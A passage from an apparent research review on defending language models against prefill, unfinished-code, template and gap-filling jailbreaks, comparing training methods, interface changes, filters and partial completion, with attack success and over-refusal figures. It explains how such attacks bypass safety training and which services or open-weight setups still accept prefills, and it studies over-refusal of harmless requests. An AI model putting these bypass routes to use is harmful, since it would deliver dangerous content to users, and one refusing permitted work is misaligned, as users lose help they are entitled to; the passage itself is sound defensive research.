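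The first part is a recovery example, in which the harmful answer can break off at any point. The second part trains the model to give the word "sorry" a high probability at every position in that answer. With a 200-token harmful answer, the model therefore trains on one switch to a refusal in the first part and 200 in the second.

The researchers trained the pretrained version of Llama 3 70B on 60,000 ordinary instructions and 3,000 harmful ones, and tested the two parts separately. People judged the answers:

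| Safety training | Unfinished code | Text completion | Reworded request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86% | 95% | 76% |
| Recovery examples | 88% | 25% | 78% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 28% | 5% | 36% |
| Both | 21.5% | 4% | 24% |

The first column is for Ren and colleagues' CodeAttack. For the second, the researchers removed the chat template's markers and rephrased the request as a statement for the model to continue. The safety training had covered neither format, because its harmful examples were written as ordinary instructions.

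Training on recovery examples alone helped a great deal when the model was continuing ordinary text but not at all when it was completing code, as the recognition view predicts. Adding the second part of the loss cut the success of the code attack by about two thirds without any harmful code in the training data, so a model can evidently be protected in a format without training on harmful examples in that format.

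A likely reason is that CodeAttack usually disguises the request, and the harmful words appear only as the model puts the pieces together. A model that can refuse at any point can still do so then. This agrees with Chua and colleagues' finding that signals of harm rise while a model answers this attack. Preference training on the same safe and harmful answers left CodeAttack's success rate unchanged, so including harmful answers in the data was not enough on its own.

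The full method raised over-refusal on XSTest from 18.8% to 64%. One possible reason is that the first words of a harmful answer are often harmless in themselves, yet the loss trains the model to say "sorry" there too. Adding 200 borderline examples to the training data lowered over-refusal to 18%, while the average attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. This is a good tradeoff, since the attack success rate with ordinary training was 70.6%. However, the 200 examples came from XSTest itself, so the benefit could be smaller for harmless requests written in another style.

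### Deleting the answer and starting again

A recovery example keeps the harmful beginning in the response and follows it with a refusal that doesn't fit it. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, instead taught models to write a special reset token once an answer had become unsafe, and then to start the answer again. Software deletes everything up to and including that token before the user sees the reply. If the coherence view is right, this should be easier to learn, because the model doesn't have to fit a refusal into a sentence it has already begun.

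The first stage uses the same kind of loss as training on recovery examples, with the reset token placed before the refusal. A safety classifier picks beginnings that are already recognizably unsafe, so the model has something to detect. The second stage is preference training with two kinds of pairs. One kind trains the model to prefer an unsafe beginning followed by a reset and a safe answer to the complete unsafe answer. The other discourages needless resets by training the model to prefer an uninterrupted safe answer to a safe beginning followed by a reset and an unsafe answer.

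Most of the benefit came from the second stage, preference training. Llama 3 8B reset 0.2% of its answers to harmful test prompts after the first stage and 49.9% after the second. When the researchers prefilled a short agreement to help, the fully trained model gave harmful answers to 2.6% of requests, compared with 85% for a model trained on the same data without resets. For Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding rates were 11.6% and 50.4%.

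The training data contained no attacks, so these results show that the models generalized to some extent. But AutoDAN, an automated method that writes long jailbreak prompts, still succeeded on 37% of requests with Llama and 60% with Gemma. The researchers suggest that its prompts were too different from anything in the training data. They did not test unfinished tables, forms or code.

On a test of general helpfulness, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 out of 10 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96. The models almost never reset outside the safety tests. In those tests, they sometimes reset after a safe beginning, and resets delayed the first useful token by a second on average. These results don't measure the over-refusal rate, because a model can still give a helpful answer after a reset.

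The study also assumes that attackers cannot block the reset token or lower its probability. This is reasonable for a company's own service, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can do both.

Starting again is wasteful if only one row of a long table is harmful. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore lets the model go back to any earlier point and replace just the unsafe passage. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model outputs the type of violation and how far back to go.

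### Training on three unfinished endings

Kim and colleagues had found that models were vulnerable to unfinished questions. To try to fix this, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to immediately refuse 1,000 harmful prompts that stopped at a comma, a phrase that introduces an example, or a phrase that announces a method. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

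After tuning, the ending that announces a method drew clearly fewer harmful answers on the test questions, and the model refused sooner after it. Results for the other trained endings changed little. Among the endings not used in training, results also improved for the numbered step, but most of the others led to more harmful answers and later refusals than before. Results improved more for complete questions, which the tuning was not meant to address, than for incomplete ones.

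After the same training, Qwen3 4B's refusals came earlier, but it gave harmful answers more often and its text quality declined. Kim and colleagues think the training conflicted with the model's tendency to reinterpret harmful requests in a safe way.

They conclude that this kind of tuning is not enough, and suggest that the Llama model learned to react to a distinctive phrase. A phrase that introduces an example is too common in harmless text to serve as a warning. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment tests the general idea only narrowly.

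The small number of examples is probably not the main problem, since Qi and colleagues got large improvements with only 256. Their examples broke off at up to 100 different positions in many answers, while Kim and colleagues' prompts had only three endings. Kim and colleagues also don't describe any harmless prompts with the same endings in the training data, so the training did not discourage the model from relying on those endings alone.

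The position of the refusal matters too. In the training example printed in the paper, the unfinished sentence is part of the user's instruction, and the refusal comes at the very start of the model's response. The model therefore had no practice in abandoning an answer it had already started. The training also used only example answers, and in the backtracking study that stage changed little by itself.

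The experiment is good evidence that developers can't fix this weakness by patching a few phrases, but weaker evidence against training models to refuse partway through. A fairer test would use many kinds of unfinished text, keep some kinds out of training, and pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one that breaks off in the same way. It would also measure over-refusal, which Kim and colleagues did not do after the tuning.

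### Harmful completions, code and examples in the prompt

Another approach is to make harmful text less likely throughout the answer. Chae, Jin and Kim (2025), in *From Threat to Tool*, used an attack to get harmful answers from models that normally refuse, and paired each one with the model's own refusal. A safety classifier discarded pairs in which the refusal was unsafe or the harmful answer was safe. They then trained models to prefer the refusal, using the loss

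−log σ( (β/T) log π(r | x) − (β/T′) log π(h | x) − γ ),

where σ is the logistic function, T and T′ are the lengths of the refusal and the harmful answer, β sets the scale and γ is the margin by which the refusal should win. Dividing by length matters because refusals are short and harmful answers are long. If a 20-token refusal and a 400-token harmful answer both have an average log-probability of −1 per token, their totals are −20 and −400, but the loss treats them as equal.

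Chae and colleagues report that the training made models more robust to harmful prompts and preserved their scores on general tests such as MMLU, a set of knowledge questions. Those scores don't measure whether the models refuse harmless requests. The safety tests used new requests, which challenge a model less than a new format would. The refusals in the training pairs also begin at the first token, so the model doesn't practise refusing after a harmful beginning. Similar preference training failed against CodeAttack, which is a reason to doubt that this method would work on unfinished code.

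*PurpCode* (2025), a training recipe for coding models, is closer to what the recognition view recommends. It first teaches a model to reason about explicit security rules before answering, then uses reinforcement learning to reward safety and usefulness. The training prompts cover a wide range of harmful coding requests, and the study reports both better safety and less over-refusal. But the recipe targets safer coding in general, so its results are only indirect evidence about incomplete code.

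Before most of this work, some researchers hoped to avoid retraining by putting example refusals in the prompt. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024) found that such examples could protect against prefills if their answers began by agreeing and then switched to a refusal with a word such as "however", which makes the switch sound natural. These are like the recovery examples used in training, but they appear in the prompt instead. They protected models of different sizes, but also made those models refuse harmless requests more often.

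### Giving the model a new opening

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues propose any-depth alignment as an alternative to retraining. The method uses the chat template's marker for the start of the model's turn. During ordinary safety training, refusals nearly always follow this marker. The researchers found that inserting it again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse.

In one version, software pauses the answer at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and copies the conversation. It adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and stops the answer. Otherwise, it deletes the copy and the original answer continues. The other version applies a linear probe to the model's activations at the inserted marker and stops the answer if the probe detects harm.

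After a 500-token prefill, Gemma 2 9B refused 79% to 94% of requests with the first version, and the probe stopped at least 99.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 normally refused fewer than a quarter of requests after 100 tokens of prefill, but with the first version it refused at least 90% at every prefill length up to 2,500 tokens. The researchers could not test the probe on Claude because they had no access to its activations.

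The first-words view predicts this, since the marker gives the model a new set of first words. The coherence view explains it equally well, because the start of a new turn is also a natural break. The probe's success suggests that models still detect the harm far into a prefilled answer, which is evidence against the recognition view for this attack.

A new opening helps only if the model would refuse at that point. On Ministral 8B, which has weaker safety training, four prompt-based attacks succeeded 60% of the time on average with the first version and 2% with the probe. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data, the probe still stopped over 99% of Gemma's answers that began with a 100-token prefill.

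On harmless XSTest requests, the first version raised a false alarm 6.2% of the time and the probe 0.4%. These figures are lower than Gemma's own refusal rate of 14% because they count only the checks' alarms, and the model's ordinary refusals would remain. Harmless programming tasks caused no false alarms, but the researchers did not test harmful code, tables or forms with missing parts. The probe takes about 25 milliseconds per check. Like backtracking, the method protects only models whose operator controls the software.

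### Ending the text in every gap

A masked diffusion language model may have no room for a refusal, either in the gap it is filling or after it. A2D, a method developed by Jeung and colleagues, solves this by using the token that normally marks the end of a text to signal refusal, because a single token fits in a gap of any size.

The training data has 30,000 examples. For a harmful answer, the software masks a random share of the tokens, and the model learns to put the end-of-text token in every masked position. If pancake recipes were forbidden, for example, the model would be given "Sift the [gap] into a [gap]" and learn to fill both gaps with that token. For safe answers, including refusals, it learns to restore the original words as usual. The share of masked tokens varies from almost none to all, so the training covers every stage of writing.

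Jeung and colleagues applied this training to models that already had ordinary safety training:

| Test | LLaDA before | LLaDA after | Dream before | Dream after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text with gaps | 82.9% | 1.3% | 84.4% | 0% |
| Prefill | 69.6% | 1.9% | 64.0% | 0% |
| Reworded request in an unfinished template | 56.5% | 16.7% | 41.5% | 9.4% |
| General ability | 66.6 | 66.2 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
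| Mathematics and science | 41.4 | 40.6 | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| Coding | 32.6 | 35.0 | 57.4 | 57.4 |

The first three rows are attack success rates, and the rest are test scores. Extra training on ordinary refusals barely affected the attack in the first row, which still succeeded 79.6% of the time on LLaDA and 85.4% on Dream. The position of the refusal within the training examples therefore matters much more than the number of refusals.

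The attacks were not in the training data, but the first one closely resembles the training task, because both ask the model to fill gaps in fixed harmful text. So does the researchers' test with one missing sentence, which A2D also blocked almost completely. The third row is a harder test of unfamiliar formats, because the unfinished template is in the prompt and the model writes the whole answer. A2D reduced that attack's success rate by more than two thirds, but most of the remaining failures were in that row.

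The end-of-text token worked better than an unfamiliar symbol, a common word or a rare word. With those alternatives, the attack with gaps still succeeded at most 3.1% of the time, but MMLU scores were 3 to 8 points lower. The researchers suggest that the end-of-text token does less damage because models already write it often, as filler after short answers.

Training caused little, if any, extra refusal of harmless requests. The trained models answered every harmless XSTest request. On 70 long, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, LLaDA's compliance fell from 55.7% to 47.1%, while that of LLaDA 1.5, a later version, rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. Each change amounts to six prompts, and the two go in opposite directions, so the results show no consistent increase in refusals.

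Protecting diffusion models without retraining seems to be harder. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) adjust a model's activations as it writes, and mask part of the text again if the first block is classified as unsafe. With LLaDA, this cut the success rate of a simple prefix attack to 2.4% or less on three test sets. Attacks that fix text around gaps still succeeded 63% to 70% of the time, compared with 86% to 89% without the method. Lee and colleagues did not test A2D under the same conditions, and their attack success rates for Dream without any defense were far lower than Jeung and colleagues', so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

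## Changing the interface and the reply

Companies that run their own models can block some of these attacks without retraining them. The simplest step is to stop accepting prefills, so that the model always writes the first words of its answer.

### The end of prefilling on Claude

Anthropic removed support for prefills in 2026, starting with the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview. A request that ends with a partly written answer now returns an error. Earlier models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, still accept prefills.

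Anthropic's stated reason is that newer models follow instructions so well that most tasks that used prefilling no longer need it. However, the company had already examined prefills as a safety matter, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on them among its risk areas. OpenAI has been more direct about safety. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, quotes an OpenAI engineer who told customers that the company had no plans to offer prefilling because "it's so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training".

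Anthropic suggests a replacement for each common use:

| Purpose of the prefill | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Produce a format such as JSON | Ask for the format, or enforce it with a schema |
| Sort items into categories | Supply a tool or schema that lists the valid labels |
| Skip the introduction | Tell the model to answer directly, and delete any preamble afterwards |
| Avoid needless refusals | Write a clear request |
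| Resume an interrupted answer | Quote the end of the answer in a user message and ask the model to go on |
| Repeat a reminder in a long conversation | Put the reminder in a user message |

The advice on interrupted answers is to move the half-finished text from the model's answer to the user's message. Deng and colleagues tested the same change, and their results suggest that it lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, since Qwen2.5 sometimes complied with harmful requests whichever place the text was in.

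Enforced schemas restore some of the control that prefills gave, as Zhang, Li and colleagues showed in their attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-5. Developers can also still add invented model messages earlier in a conversation with Claude. Dai and Patel used this method to present their harmful examples to other models.

Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a related change. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 reject the setting that let developers force a model to reply with a tool call, which is a structured request to another program with fields to fill in. The model can therefore always reply in words instead. Anthropic gives no safety reason for this change either.

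Rejecting prefills can disrupt normal use, although Do expects no such effect and recommends that every service reject them. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for software that developers use to build AI agents, describes silent failures and malformed requests when a conversation ended with a message from the model. Agno's fix adds a user message to the end of such conversations. The unfinished answer stays in place, but the model has to start a new turn, which is where refusals normally begin. Any-depth alignment deliberately creates the same kind of opportunity to refuse.

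### Where prefills still get through

Whether a user can prefill a model's reply depends on the service as well as the model. In April 2026, Do tried 14 kinds of prefill on 11 models, with 420 attempts per model. OpenAI's own service rejects prefills, but Microsoft's Azure accepted them for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Google's cloud accepted them for Gemini and rejected them for Claude Opus 4.6. Amazon's Bedrock rejected them for both models Do tried there.

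The attacks succeeded in 15.7% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8.3% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.4% on GPT-4o. The rate was zero on the three models accessed through Amazon's service, which blocked prefills. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, gave harmful answers to nearly every request when Struppek and colleagues could prefill it themselves, so its zero rate was due to Amazon's block rather than the model's own resistance.

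Do's rates are averages over single attempts with every kind of prefill, strong and weak, so they must be lower than the rates for the best kind. The test also had no control without prefills, so GPT-4o mini's two successes in 420 attempts could have happened without them.

A service may also accept a prefill without letting the model continue it. In one printed example, GPT-4o receives the start of a JSON object and replies with a new object. Azure may have treated the supplied text as a finished message, in which case the model still wrote its own opening.

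None of this can protect an open-weight model from the person running it. The check is part of the server software, which handles a request before the model does, and anyone who downloads the parameters can choose software without it. According to Do, three popular programs for running models, Ollama, vLLM and TGI, accept prefills by default. Amazon can protect the copy of DeepSeek-R1 that it hosts, but no other copy. Struppek and colleagues point out that open-weight models have to rely mainly on internal safeguards, whereas closed models typically rely on external ones. Internal safeguards come from training, and users can weaken them with further training.

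Blocking prefills at the interface doesn't change the model itself. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, although customers can't prefill either model. This weakness would matter again if prefills could reach the model some other way.

For models that still accept prefills, a warning may help. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a warning in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, that told Claude Opus 4.5 someone might have inserted text into its side of the conversation. The model's resistance to such text rose by 17 to 45 percentage points, and its detection rate rose by 24 to 28 points. The insertions pushed the model towards positions opposed to its own, so the gain may not carry over to harmful instructions. An attacker who writes the system prompt can also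 leave out the warning.

### Refusals that a program can detect

A recipe app that expects a number and a unit can't use a sentence explaining why the model won't help. If the software enforces the format, the model can't write that sentence. Without enforcement, the model can write it, but the app may crash or save the refusal as an ingredient.

OpenAI's structured outputs, released in August 2024, deal with this by giving refusals a separate field outside the developer's schema. The app checks that field first and reads the recipe only if the field is empty. In an early audit, Cisco got past the refusal mechanism within hours of its release. That result and the later schema attacks on GPT-5 suggest that the field lets an app detect a refusal but doesn't make the model refuse.

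Claude's version has no such field. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that when Claude refuses, the response instead lists "refusal" as the reason it stopped, and the refusal message takes precedence over the schema. The grammar also doesn't apply to the model's reasoning, so Claude can consider a request in ordinary text before it starts writing in the required format.

The refusal may also come from outside the model. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes separate classifiers that, since Claude 4, can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. They can stop it in the middle of a sentence or a table row, where the model itself might be unlikely to refuse. Claude Opus 5.5 has one classifier for cybersecurity and another for biology, and the response to a declined request includes the policy area. If a form serves some other harmful purpose, such as fraud, refusal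 may still depend on the model itself.

Developers have to look for these signals. Anthropic warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a program that monitors only errors will miss it.

### Filters on the request and the answer

A filter can read the user's request, the model's answer or both, and the best choice depends on why the model fails. For prefills, Kwon recommends filtering the request, because text in the answer can't affect a classifier that never reads it. The same filter could easily miss CodeAttack, which disguises the request. A filter on the answer is more likely to catch that attack, because the harmful content appears as the model writes.

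Checking each piece of text separately can also miss harm that is apparent only when the pieces are read together. An opening such as "Here are the steps" is harmless after a question about pancakes but alarming after a question that the model would normally refuse. In a later version of their study of prefills, Li, Hu and colleagues tested several defenses and found that ordinary content filters gave limited protection. A detector that examined how the prefill related to the prompt did better. Such a detector is useful only to services that still accept prefills, and rejecting all prefills is simpler.

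Filters do better against jailbreaks in general. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) tested attacks on the whole system, with filters on both input and output. It used 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter, which suggests that studies that test the model without filters overstate how often attacks succeed in practice.

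"At least one" is a generous standard, though, because a company can't know in advance which filter will catch the next attack. Running them all would increase false alarms. If five filters each wrongly flag 3% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they flag 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%. The defenses that Tan and colleagues tried on comics also led to refusals of harmless requests.

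### Replying to a partly harmful form

A filter that stops an answer usually stops all of it. That is wasteful when most of a form is harmless. Suppose the owner of a bakery that opens next week pastes in an unfinished web page and asks a model to complete it. The page has empty fields for a description of the bread, answers to two common questions, and three customer reviews with names and star ratings. The bakery has no customers yet, so the reviews would be fake. The model could reply in four ways:

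| Reply | What the owner receives | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the whole form | A sentence declining to help | No usable text, and no hint about which field was the problem |
| Fill the harmless fields and explain the rest | The description, the two answers and a note about the reviews | The note may not survive when the owner copies the page |
| Leave marked blanks | The same text, with "add a real review here" in each review field | Little room to explain why |
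| Offer a safe alternative | The same text, and an offer to write a message asking the first customers for reviews | The owner didn't ask for it |

Refusing the whole form is the worst option here. The other three options work well together. The model can fill in the harmless fields, mark the blanks, explain them in a sentence, and offer to write the message.

The reward that Yuan and colleagues describe for GPT-5, helpfulness multiplied by safety, favors the same answer. With invented scores, a curt refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, a complete page with fake reviews 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, and a page with the reviews left blank 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If filling in one field were dangerous enough to reduce the safety score to zero, the whole answer would get no reward, however good the other fields were.

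Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude also allows Claude to help with part of a task. It asks Claude to be open about declining the rest and not to pass off a weaker result as a complete one. Claude may suggest a safer route to the user's goal but shouldn't carry out a different task unasked. So the model should suggest the message to customers rather than insert it into the review fields. These rules cover tasks in general, and applying them to a template still takes judgment.

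Partial completion works for the bakery because the fields are independent, and the description of the bread is harmless without the reviews. In a harmful five-step procedure, filling in four steps and leaving one blank could still reveal most of the dangerous information. The purpose of the whole form also matters. If the bakery didn't exist and the page were meant to collect deposits, a good description would make the fraud more convincing, and the model should refuse to fill in any of the form.

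If the coherence view is right, marked blanks would also help by letting the model decline without breaking off the structure it is completing. Multiple-choice tests by Chen, Wu and colleagues give this some support. A refusal option nearly ended compliance in several stronger models, though not in Llama 3.1 8B.

If a program will read the form, the form's schema has to allow blanks. A developer can let a field hold either text or null, the standard value for "nothing here", although Anthropic limits a request to 16 fields with alternative types. A null doesn't show whether the model declined or lacked the information, so the developer could add a second field with the fixed labels "filled", "unknown" and "declined".

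Many existing tests would score such replies inaccurately. *RMCBench*, for example, counted any completion as a failure to refuse, and a search for refusal phrases could easily miss a short note inside a table cell. A fairer test would count the harmful fields the model filled in and the harmless ones it left blank.
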